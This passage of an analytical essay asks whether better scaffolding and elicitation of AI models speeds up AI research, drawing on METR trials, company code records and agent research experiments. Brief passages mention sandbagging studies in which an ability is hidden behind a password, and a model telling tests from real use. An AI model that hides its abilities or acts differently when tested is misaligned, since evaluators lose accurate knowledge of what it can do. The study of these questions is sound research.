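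It is also unclear how far the gains combine. If they multiplied, four techniques worth a factor of 5 each would give a factor of 625. The survey suggests that the true figure is usually much lower when the techniques target the same task, and one of its examples supports this. The developers of AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters, and its solve rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the six accounted for the whole net gain, and the last one slightly lowered the score. Eli and Joel later extended the survey for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses risks from AI. They concluded that there was too little data for good forecasts and that researchers should run experiments on how well techniques combine.

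### Strong models writing scaffolds for a weaker one

The more recent experiment by Qian and colleagues, in which strong models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, followed several of the six steps. It used four benchmarks with 3,900 questions in all. Some questions ask whether a character who missed an event knows about it. Others ask what one character thinks another believes, with up to four layers of belief, or what someone is looking for, based on their movements. Each strong model could test its scaffold on 195 sample questions with answers.

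Of the 72 runs, 57 produced scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. The model's average accuracy was 0.488 when it was asked each question directly, without a scaffold. All 57 scaffolds raised its accuracy, to an average of 0.763, a gain of 0.275. The best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5, reached 0.912. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without a scaffold, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.939 with a scaffold that people had designed for this kind of question.

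The gains carried over to new questions, with accuracy on the sample questions overstating final accuracy by only about 0.02 on average. Repeated runs usually gave similar results, but in one case the best and worst of three repeats differed by 0.201. The largest differences arose when the strong model wrote rules to answer questions directly, because one logical error in such a rule can make hundreds of answers wrong. Building a single scaffold and measuring it once could therefore have produced a very misleading figure.

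The baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. On one benchmark with two possible answers per question, GPT-5.4-mini got only 41% right, which is worse than guessing, so ignorance alone can't explain its score. The model probably lost points by giving answers in the wrong form or by misreading questions that asked for the least likely option, and the scaffolds corrected both problems. A carefully written ordinary prompt might have recovered some of those points without a scaffold.

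It is also unclear how much of the final score is due to GPT-5.4-mini. Scaffolds that answered more of the questions in code tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). In one run, the code answered almost every question without the model and scored 0.879. This helps anyone who wants the answers, but such a score measures the code rather than the model.

A stronger model wasn't essential, though. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote scaffolds for itself, it gained 0.17 to 0.22, depending on the coding software it used. Scaffolds that other models wrote in the same software added 0.27 to 0.31. More reasoning while writing the scaffold also helped. Claude Opus 4.7's scaffolds averaged 0.711 at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.856 at its highest. Testing more often on the sample questions made almost no difference.

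These benchmarks test reasoning about other minds and contain no AI R&D tasks. Each question is short and has one correct answer from a fixed list, and a simple rule answers nearly all the questions on one of the four benchmarks. Research tasks such as choosing an experiment or diagnosing a failed training run rarely have these features. Even within the study, code could answer only about a third of the questions on the benchmark with the most free-form dialogue. The gain of 0.275 shows how much a scaffold can help when a task has structure to exploit, and it would be a mistake to use it as an estimate for AI research.

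### Whether stronger models gain less

The remaining 15 runs applied the sixth step to Gemini-3.5-flash, which scored 0.761 without a scaffold. Qian and colleagues had five models write scaffolds for both Gemini-3.5-flash and the weaker GPT-5.4-mini. The average gain was 0.110 for Gemini-3.5-flash and 0.262 for GPT-5.4-mini, and all five models produced a larger gain for GPT-5.4-mini.

Part of this difference arises because a model that starts at 0.761 can't gain more than 0.239. The two gains eliminated similar shares of each model's errors, 51% and 46%. But that similarity comes from one benchmark, which a simple rule nearly solves and where both models started at about the level of guessing. On the other three, GPT-5.4-mini gained 23 points on average and Gemini-3.5-flash less than one. All five of the models that wrote scaffolds made Gemini-3.5-flash worse on at least one benchmark, usually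 one where it had already been doing well, but none made GPT-5.4-mini worse on any benchmark.

Some older techniques instead help larger models more. The benefit of chain of thought grows with model size, and according to the Epoch AI survey, small versions of Toolformer had difficulty learning to use their tools.

How much a model gains from elicitation may depend more on how many fixable errors it still makes than on its overall strength. On the benchmark where both models started near chance, Gemini-3.5-flash gained at least as much as GPT-5.4-mini. A frontier model probably makes few such errors on short questions but may make many on long, unfamiliar tasks, and AI research consists largely of such tasks. When the outside researcher tries her scaffold on a stronger model, she should therefore choose tasks that the model still fails. If she uses tasks it has already mastered, she will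 find no transfer and won't learn whether the scaffold can help it.

### Results on software and research tasks

Software work is much closer to AI R&D than questions about what characters believe, and the evidence on software work includes a careful null result. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

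METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, lets the model take an action, shows it the result and repeats. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Anthropic's Claude Code can start extra copies to plan or search code, while OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Both products come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds.

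Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. METR randomly resampled its results many times to see how much chance could have changed them. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost an even split. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so any difference probably favoured Triframe.

METR gave each model the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. It then gave Claude Code four times as much, in case the product needed more to work well, and the time horizon barely changed. It also reviewed tasks where the products had done much worse than its own scaffolds, and found that the marking software had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. Because METR checked only these tasks, any bias from the check would have favoured the products,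 which makes the null result more convincing.

Better elicitation could still produce a meaningful gain. METR thinks that Claude Code and Codex could do moderately better with small changes, such as instructions not to give up early. It didn't test GPT-5-Codex, which may suit the Codex scaffold better. METR doubts that using this model would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large improvement. Both products are also designed for working with a person who checks in regularly, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a fully automatic run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

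Both of METR's scaffolds let the model act, see what happened and try again. Further engineering by two well-funded companies added little to that loop in the experiment, but the tie doesn't mean that scaffolds add nothing. This is the relevant comparison for the team inside the AI company, because its colleagues already have a good loop. METR had also tried versions of both companies' products on several earlier models and seen no major improvement.

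The same model and product produced a very different result on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published scientific results. Opus 4.5 did drastically better in a scaffold based on Claude Code than in the one the benchmark's maintainers had built, and the gap grew after they corrected some grading errors. So a strong model can still depend heavily on its scaffold. The most likely explanation for the difference from METR's result is that the maintainers' scaffold was a weaker baseline than METR's, though the tasks differ too. Either comparison alone would have been badly misleading about how much Claude Code adds.

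In its 2024 work on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, METR also compared outsiders' elicitation with the developer's own training on a mix of moderately easy tasks. It wanted to know how much more dangerous a model might become after release if its developer, or someone who had stolen it, did modest further work on it. According to a machine-written summary on the news aggregator Pulse Augur, OpenAI's additional training raised performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to prompts and tools gave smaller gains that were not statistically significant.

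This suggests that a small outside team will struggle to add much to a model that its developer has already tuned well. But the study was small, so its non-significant result doesn't rule out a useful gain. Both models also predate those trained to reason at length, and that training later brought large improvements that METR's prompts and tools had not.

A null result can also mean that the elicitors weren't good enough. With ordinary models, nobody can tell, because nobody knows how much ability is left to find. *The Elicitation Game* avoids this problem by using models in which a known ability is hidden behind a password, as in the sandbagging experiments, so the experimenters can measure how much of it each technique recovers. But an ability that someone has deliberately locked away may be easier or harder to bring out than one that a model has never learned to use reliably.

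AISI runs elicitation experiments on cyber abilities, autonomy and criminal misuse, but its protocol describes how to run them and reports no gains of its own. The gains it mentions match the range in Epoch AI's survey and very probably come from there, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### From scaffold to training

All these gains disappear without the scaffold. A developer would benefit more if the model could learn from the scaffold and then work without it. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is possible, at least with small models.

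They used GPT-5.5 as a teacher for much smaller student models during reinforcement learning. After every ten training steps, the teacher read records of the student's attempts, identified why it was failing and wrote advice to add to the student's prompts. In a set of simulated household tasks, for example, the student often put away one object when the task called for two, so the teacher wrote a strategy for finding and placing the second. Before using new advice, the teacher compared how the student did on held-out tasks when given the new advice, the old advice or none. The student got no advice in the final test.

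The scaffold helps because of how this kind of training works. The student makes a group of attempts at each task, and the training method compares them with one another. If all of them fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to learn from the comparison. When each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a useful mixture is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

With eight attempts per group, only about 8% of groups are useful at a 1% success rate, but about 94% are useful if advice raises the rate to 30%. The student then has far more to learn from on hard tasks, even though the advice doesn't change how the method scores attempts.

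The students received no advice in the final test, yet they beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all four areas that Zhang and colleagues tried. Success on the household tasks rose by 7.2 points to 93.9%, and accuracy on questions that required a search rose by 4.0 points to 46.1%. The gains in mathematics were smaller, at 1.4 points for one student and 2.0 for another. One of these two students also beat an earlier method that used hints written in advance, and its training took 350 steps instead of 1,100.

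The fourth area, writing programs for the chips that run AI models, is real AI R&D work. The share of correct programs rose from 59% to 63% on the easiest of three levels, from 50% to 54% on the second, and by only one percentage point on the hardest. The share that were both correct and faster than the standard version rose from 20% to 25% on the second level and by only one point on the hardest.

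Training with a badly managed scaffold worked less well than training with none. Without the check on held-out tasks, success on the household tasks fell to 79.8%, about 7 points below ordinary reinforcement learning. A fixed set of published advice did slightly worse than that. Showing the advice in every prompt also hurt, probably because the student model never had to practise without it. In the main experiments, at most half of the groups in each class of task received the general advice.

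The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Zhang and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier papers, and counting training steps leaves out the extra attempts that the held-out checks require. The teacher cost only a few dollars per run, so a developer would have little reason not to try the method.

The outside researcher's scaffold can therefore affect a later model even if that model never runs inside it. During training, a developer could use the kind of advice her scaffold gives at each step and then remove it. How much this matters at the frontier is uncertain. The students had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and their teachers were all much stronger models. A company training its best model has no stronger teacher, and these experiments don't show whether a model could teach itself in the same way.

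## From better task scores to faster AI research

A scaffold that raises a model's success rate saves a researcher time only when she uses the model's work, and she usually has to check that work first. Benchmark scores don't account for this checking time, because a program grades the answers. How much time she saves depends on how often the model succeeds on her own tasks and on how long checking takes compared with doing the task herself.

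Suppose a task takes her h hours by hand. With the model, she spends c hours giving instructions and checking the result, and if the result is wrong she does the whole task herself. If the model succeeds with probability p, she works s times faster on such tasks, where

s = h / (c + (1 − p)h).

Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours by hand, and delegating it to an AI takes her one hour of instructing and checking. A scaffold that raises the success rate p from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts her average time from 3.4 hours to 2.6, so the speedup s rises from about 1.2 to 1.5. If tasks like this make up 30% of research work and the labour elasticity is 0.4, research as a whole goes about 2.6% faster, which adds about ten days of progress over a year. If her real tasks are messier than the benchmark and the success rate on them rises by only 10 points, the gain is about five days.

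The model saves time only if p is larger than c/h. If instructing and checking took two hours instead of one, a model that succeeded 40% of the time would make her slower, and she might keep using it if she didn't notice the slowdown.

### Trials with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial, run for METR, in which AI slowed developers down without their noticing. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

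Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had expected savings of nearly 40%.

Earlier experiments had found speedups of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks. In one, programmers wrote a basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. The projects in the METR trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers already knew them well. A tool can therefore speed up work on small, well-specified problems and still slow down experts on their own projects.

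The trial also kept developers from appearing more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into three, because they defined the tasks before the coin flip. But the result reflects the models and habits of early 2025, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say that better prompting or scaffolding, which the trial did not test, might have produced a speedup with the same models.

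METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second trial that began in August 2025. It covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. AI cut task time by 18% for those ten and by 4% for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals run from a clear speedup to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they were unwilling to do by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken. The missing developers and tasks probably hide part of the speedup, because they are the ones for which AI seemed most useful. METR thinks developers were getting more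 out of AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more.

The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant wrote that he had held back important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the second trial to explore how much such choices could matter. It deliberately used values that favoured large speedups and arrived at about 20%, which is useful for indicating what selection could hide but is not a best guess.

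Surveys avoid the problem of missing tasks, but they again rely on people's judgement, which can be wishful. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. By the respondents' own account, much of the extra speed went into less valuable work. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

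### More code, and the cost of checking it

Company records cover far more work than a trial can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The study measured productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted, normally after colleagues review them. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

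The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But this raw figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, relative to other developers at the company in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects that were not clearly different from zero, although they argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

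The gain in output grew over time, from about 12% when a developer first used AI to a doubling after about nine months of use. Part of this growth may be a form of elicitation, since people were learning to get more out of their tools. But better models also arrived during those months, and developers use AI more when they are busy. When He and colleagues tested for a jump in output after each new model, they found an equally large jump after an invented release date, so their data cannot separate the effect of better models from the general rise in AI use.

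The developers do not seem to have inflated the count, since their pull requests got larger. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits the slowdown that METR found on mature projects. It also suggests that a scaffold would speed up research more in a new experimental codebase than in a training system that a frontier company has built up over years.

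Much of the extra work fell on reviewers. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Software reviewed most of the rest. The proportion of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against slower damage, such as code that nobody understands.

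Developers of AI software face the same trade-off. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI R&D repositories from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappears after controlling for who contributed the code. The human review rate for contributors called "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% before coding agents existed. AI therefore explains at most part of the difference.

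In the formula for s, skipping review makes c smaller and the apparent speedup larger. If the code is wrong, the team loses the saved time later, and in research the error may produce a false result that sends the team in the wrong direction for a month. Output figures from a team that has cut back on review therefore overstate its progress by an unknown amount.

Even sound code may not lead to anything people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A release also requires testing, coordination and decisions about what to build. In research, the equivalent of a release is a finding that changes how someone trains the next model, and the number of lines or pull requests is an even worse measure of such findings than of releases.

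### Choosing what to study

Many AI R&D benchmarks give an agent a number to improve, such as the speed of a training run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open-ended research, which such benchmarks leave out. They took the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

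An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, worked on each question for six days. It had $3,000 for model use, money for specialised chips, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. They gave one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines. People stepped in only to fix a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. This was better than expected. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

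The agents' research decisions were much worse. Both began with ideas that the original authors found reasonable, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more compute or faster coding would not have fixed the main problem.

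These results come from only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Still, the grades were not close. It is less clear how much frontier development depends on such open-ended work. If a company can make most of its progress by improving numbers that a program can check, an agent with poor judgement could still greatly speed up that progress.

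Agents have already beaten experts at one problem of that kind, speeding up the training of small models, and Anthropic's automated alignment researchers have done well at another, using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic has also compared its models with human researchers on decisions during AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. These figures are self-reported, and choosing well at one point in a project is easier than running the whole project. The increase still suggests that research judgement is improving, so the loss at this stage may shrink.

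The outside researcher can also supply the judgement herself, by choosing the question and leaving the experiments to her scaffold. The model then speeds up only the engineering, and her own thinking soon limits how fast the work can go.

### What the companies report

AI companies have the best data on their own research, but outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR worked out what this might mean for research, though he presents the result as his own opinion and notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

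Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, an eightfold increase in code then multiplies a researcher's output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83. The bottleneck formula gives only 1.78 for an eightfold speedup of half the work, because it keeps the mix of tasks fixed. Kwa would reply that the mix must have changed, because with a fixed mix, total code output could not even have doubled.

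To convert a researcher's output into the pace of R&D, he uses Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that labour has an exponent of about 0.55 and compute has the remaining 0.45. Multiplying a researcher's output by 2.83 then multiplies the pace of R&D by 1.77. The table applies the same exponent to Kwa's more cautious estimates.

| Assumption about the extra code | Researcher's output | Pace of R&D |
|---|---|---|
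| Every line is worth as much as before | 2.83 times | 1.77 times |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code | 2.33 to 2.66 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.84 to 2.08 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

The factor of 1.83 is a rough estimate from METR's first trial, where developers wrote longer code when they could use AI. Kwa also suspects that people now build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. His central estimate is that a researcher's output increases about 2.5-fold, which corresponds to R&D moving about 1.65 times as fast. This speedup is much smaller than the eightfold increase, even though he assumes researchers spend their time sensibly.

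Anthropic's own account is roughly consistent with this. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, it said AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. The same report includes the staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain. With an exponent of 0.55, a true fourfold gain would make progress 2.1 times as fast. If AI's effect was indeed well short of a doubling, either the staff overestimated the gain or labour matters less than Greenblatt thinks. Both statements are self-reported, and Anthropic has not published how it estimated the effect on its pace of progress.

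The August 2026 figure of 26% for research work that Claude "leads" comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which is also self-reported. The index was only around 1% in March, so the April statement predates most of the increase, and the two together don't show that a company can automate a quarter of its research without doubling its speed. The index also measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster the work goes. If the 26% took no time and AI gave no help with the rest, labour would speed up by a factor of only 1.35. The actual effect could be smaller, because people still supervise that work, or larger, because they also use AI for the rest.

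OpenAI's evidence is just as mixed. In July 2026 it advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the smaller model's 81-page safety report does not mention this. Cunningham and colleagues summarise recent test results from Anthropic and OpenAI, in which models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. The technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That is one outsider's interpretation, but it is a reason not to infer faster research from rising benchmark scores alone.

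Estimates of research speed also help to answer whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for this is that switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, makes Anthropic's research 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, but that estimate relies on the self-reported fourfold figure. Using Kwa's range of 1.4 to 1.77 times for the pace of R&D instead gives only about 2% to 4% per point.

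That is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may be worth more than the first ones. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times a quarter later. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that progress could accelerate in narrow skills, such as optimising code for a known target, without accelerating as much in broader ones. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed are what one would expect in that case.

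### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures what better elicitation of a weaker model adds to research. METR's trials compare working with AI to working without it. The company records compare an earlier period with a later one, and the models, the tools and people's skill at using them all changed in between. A twofold gain in those records could come almost entirely from better models or largely from better use of them.

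Kirgis and colleagues came closest. They first ran Opus 4.8 on the same two questions without extended reasoning, and the results were much worse, with a shallow literature review and nearly unreadable writing. More reasoning improved both, but the agents still made the same poor research decisions. The comparison is imperfect because the team also revised the scaffold between the runs and did not ask the original authors to grade the first attempts. The team also had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, try to improve the scaffold, but it made sweeping changes based on single failures and fixed none of the main problems.

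They also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw similar failures. This makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures, but the model and the scaffold both changed, so the run can't separate their effects. METR earlier compared Claude Code with its own simple scaffold using the same model, but no researchers were involved, so the comparison measured the score and not the time saved.

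A direct test would give the same researchers the same weaker model in two scaffolds, one a plain but competent loop and the other the new design. Each researcher would list real tasks in advance, and the experimenters would randomly assign each task to a scaffold. The model version and the computing budget per task would stay the same. This would avoid much of the trouble in METR's second trial, because nobody would have to work without AI and researchers would have less reason to withhold tasks. Giving the scaffolds neutral names and making them look alike would also reduce the influence of the researchers' hopes for the new one.

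The measured time should include instructing the model and checking and repairing its work, and the experimenters should record separately how long people wait for experiments to run. Reviewers who don't know which scaffold produced a result should judge whether it is good enough to use. The researchers also need time to practise with both scaffolds, because in He and colleagues' data, a test in the first month would have detected only a small part of the eventual gain.

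For the team inside the AI company, the trial needs a third condition in which researchers use the best model and tools they already have. If the older model in its new scaffold does worse than that setup, it can speed up the safety group only if the group lacks access to that setup.

Such a trial would have to be large to detect a small effect. METR's first trial had 246 tasks and a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a margin of 5 points would take more than 3,000 tasks, or about 200 developers if each did as many tasks as in METR's trial. The outside researcher can't run a trial that large. With a few colleagues and 250 tasks, she could at best detect a change in working time of about 20% or more from her scaffold.

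Timed tasks also wouldn't measure how well a scaffold chooses what to study. To test that, experimenters could borrow the method of Kirgis and colleagues. They would give both scaffolds the same unpublished research questions, run each scaffold several times per question, and use graders who don't know which scaffold wrote which paper. Ten questions with three runs per scaffold would produce 60 papers. Expert time would probably limit the size of the experiment, since someone who has spent months on the question would need to read each paper carefully.

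Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure labour, not the pace of progress. The second step needs an estimate of how much a company's research depends on labour compared with compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly give teams more staff or more compute, but that would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The company team could ask its colleagues these questions in an afternoon, though the answers would be self-reported too.

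## Whether the gain would have come anyway, and whether earlier is worse

A scaffold that makes research faster adds to progress only until someone else would have built one as good. In the earlier example, better elicitation made research about 2.3% faster, or 8 days of progress over a year. The project adds about 4 days if the companies would have found the same improvement six months later anyway, and less than one day if they would have found it a month later. It adds nothing at a company that already has something equally good.

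"It would have happened anyway" is therefore a claim about lead time, meaning how long the next team would have taken to find the technique. Whether having it earlier is bad is a separate question, since a technique could arrive two years early and do no harm, or one month early and do a lot of harm.

### Estimating the lead time

Commercial demand shortens the lead time. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that if a problem holds back many kinds of economically valuable automation, a lot of effort will go into solving it. Many customers want a scaffold that splits a long task into steps and discards failed attempts, but few want one for studying deception in language models. The outside researcher's scaffold does both, so she should estimate a separate lead time for each part.

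Demand for an improvement doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post from the London AI safety company Conjecture, points out that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard, and that few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning before ChatGPT. An idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not have occurred to the others. This objection has weakened for coding agents, where several large companies compete, but it still applies to skills that nobody sells.

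The number of teams working on a problem gives a rough estimate of how long a discovery will take. If n teams each make the discovery at an average rate of q per year, the expected wait is 1/(nq) years. With q = 0.2, that is six months for ten teams and two and a half years for two. Real teams read the same papers and overlook the same things, so the wait for an unfashionable idea could be much longer than this estimate.

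Past cases also offer evidence, but people disagree about how to interpret them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, says in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that people independently discovered chain of thought several times within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020. He adds that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. Yet the best-known papers on it date from 2022. Conjecture says that the idea took years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, and that this delay drastically slowed progress.

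A reply under the post argues that the delay made almost no difference, because the method caught on about when models became good enough to use it. The results of Kojima and colleagues support this, since the benefit of reasoning in steps grew with model size. Still, the case shows that a method can be adopted long after it is invented. If the outside researcher finds five forum posts describing her trick, she can't conclude that the companies are using it. A careful public test of an idea already in circulation might still speed its adoption.

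There is a similar dispute about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on the method from 2017 to 2020. He thinks the team behind ChatGPT would have done this or something equally good without him, and that if nobody had adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. A critic replied in the comments that about a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that almost no other laboratory focused on capabilities built its own RLHF system in that time. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens the critic's point. But Christiano is right to count substitutes, because if another method would have had much the same effect, the lead time lasts only until someone finds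 either one.

The most important factor is what companies have already done in private, which is also the hardest for an outsider to learn. An outsider who has built a scaffold can test whether a company's best public product already matches it on her own tasks. If it does, the company has nothing to gain from her scaffold. Otherwise, the company may still have a better version for internal use, or may have tried her idea and dropped it.

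### A test of consistency

People who propose an elicitation project often say that the gain is easy to get because hardly anyone is working on it. When asked whether the project will speed up frontier companies, the same people may answer that those companies spend billions on better agents and have already taken every easy gain. Opponents object that these answers conflict if the skills that help safety research also help AI R&D. In that case, the project has little left to find if the companies have already taken the gain, and it might help them too if they haven't.

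The outside researcher could pass this test. She could claim that her scaffold improves something companies have little use for, such as spotting deception in a transcript. In that case it should add almost nothing on AI R&D tasks, which she can check. Or she could claim that the companies already have the technique and only outsiders lack it. Her project would then help outside safety researchers without speeding up the leaders, although it might still help developers who are trying to catch up. She could also claim that the technique works only on weaker models, which would explain why companies with stronger ones never looked for it. She could test that by running the scaffold on a stronger model.

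Saying that the project will probably fail isn't enough, because failure would make it harmless but would also remove the reason to fund it.

The same test applies to opponents. Anyone who fears that a small non-profit will noticeably speed up frontier AI progress has to believe that the companies missed something valuable that a few people with a modest budget could find. This has happened before, as Kojima and colleagues' five-word prompt shows. It should happen less often as more people look. METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own simple scaffolds, which suggests that easy gains on software tasks are now scarce.

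### Christiano's case for sharing

Even where the lead time is long, earlier progress may not be harmful. Christiano wrote his post on sharing information at the request of METR, then called ARC Evals, which was deciding how much to publish about its tests of language-model agents. He wanted METR to share its tasks, its results, and its observations about what agents do well and badly. He also favored sharing details of agent design that might slightly improve on the best existing agents, when testers can't easily separate those details from the results.

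Christiano mainly argues that public knowledge of what models can do reduces risk. Developers who underestimate their models won't protect them well enough against theft. Governments react largely to evidence of dangerous abilities. Even a cautious developer can fail by wrongly assuming, for example, that a model can't tell a test from real use. He thinks a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

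He thinks the harm is small partly because it is mostly outsiders who learn from such information. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of their abilities, and the companies pushing hardest are already short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would not speed them up much. This is plausible for test results but less so for a working scaffold, which an engineer can copy whether or not she learns anything about the model from it.

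Christiano also argues that progress in language-model agents is neutral or even good for safety. Writing in 2023, he meant systems that break a task into steps a person can understand and give each step to a model. A better system of this kind reaches a given level of ability with a weaker model. He thinks this makes hidden aims less likely, because the risk depends on the complexity of the model that developers train as a single unit. People can also see what the system is doing and intervene at each step.

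Christiano combines this with an argument about overhang, the ability that models already have but nobody yet uses. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, he argued, the neglected improvements would pile up like "dry tinder", and investors would pay for all of them at once when agents became valuable. Earlier work on agents would use up some of the easy improvements and so slow later progress. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day in this way would slow it by half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

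Time later may also be worth more. Suppose that each day of acceleration now gives back r days later, and that a later day is worth v times as much for safety as a day now. The trade breaks even when

r × v = 1.

With r = 0.5, a later day has to be worth two of today's. Christiano guessed that a later day was worth about that much for technical research, because researchers could study dangerous systems directly by then. He thought it was worth more for policy. If only a fifth of a day comes back (r = 0.2), a later day has to be worth five of today's.

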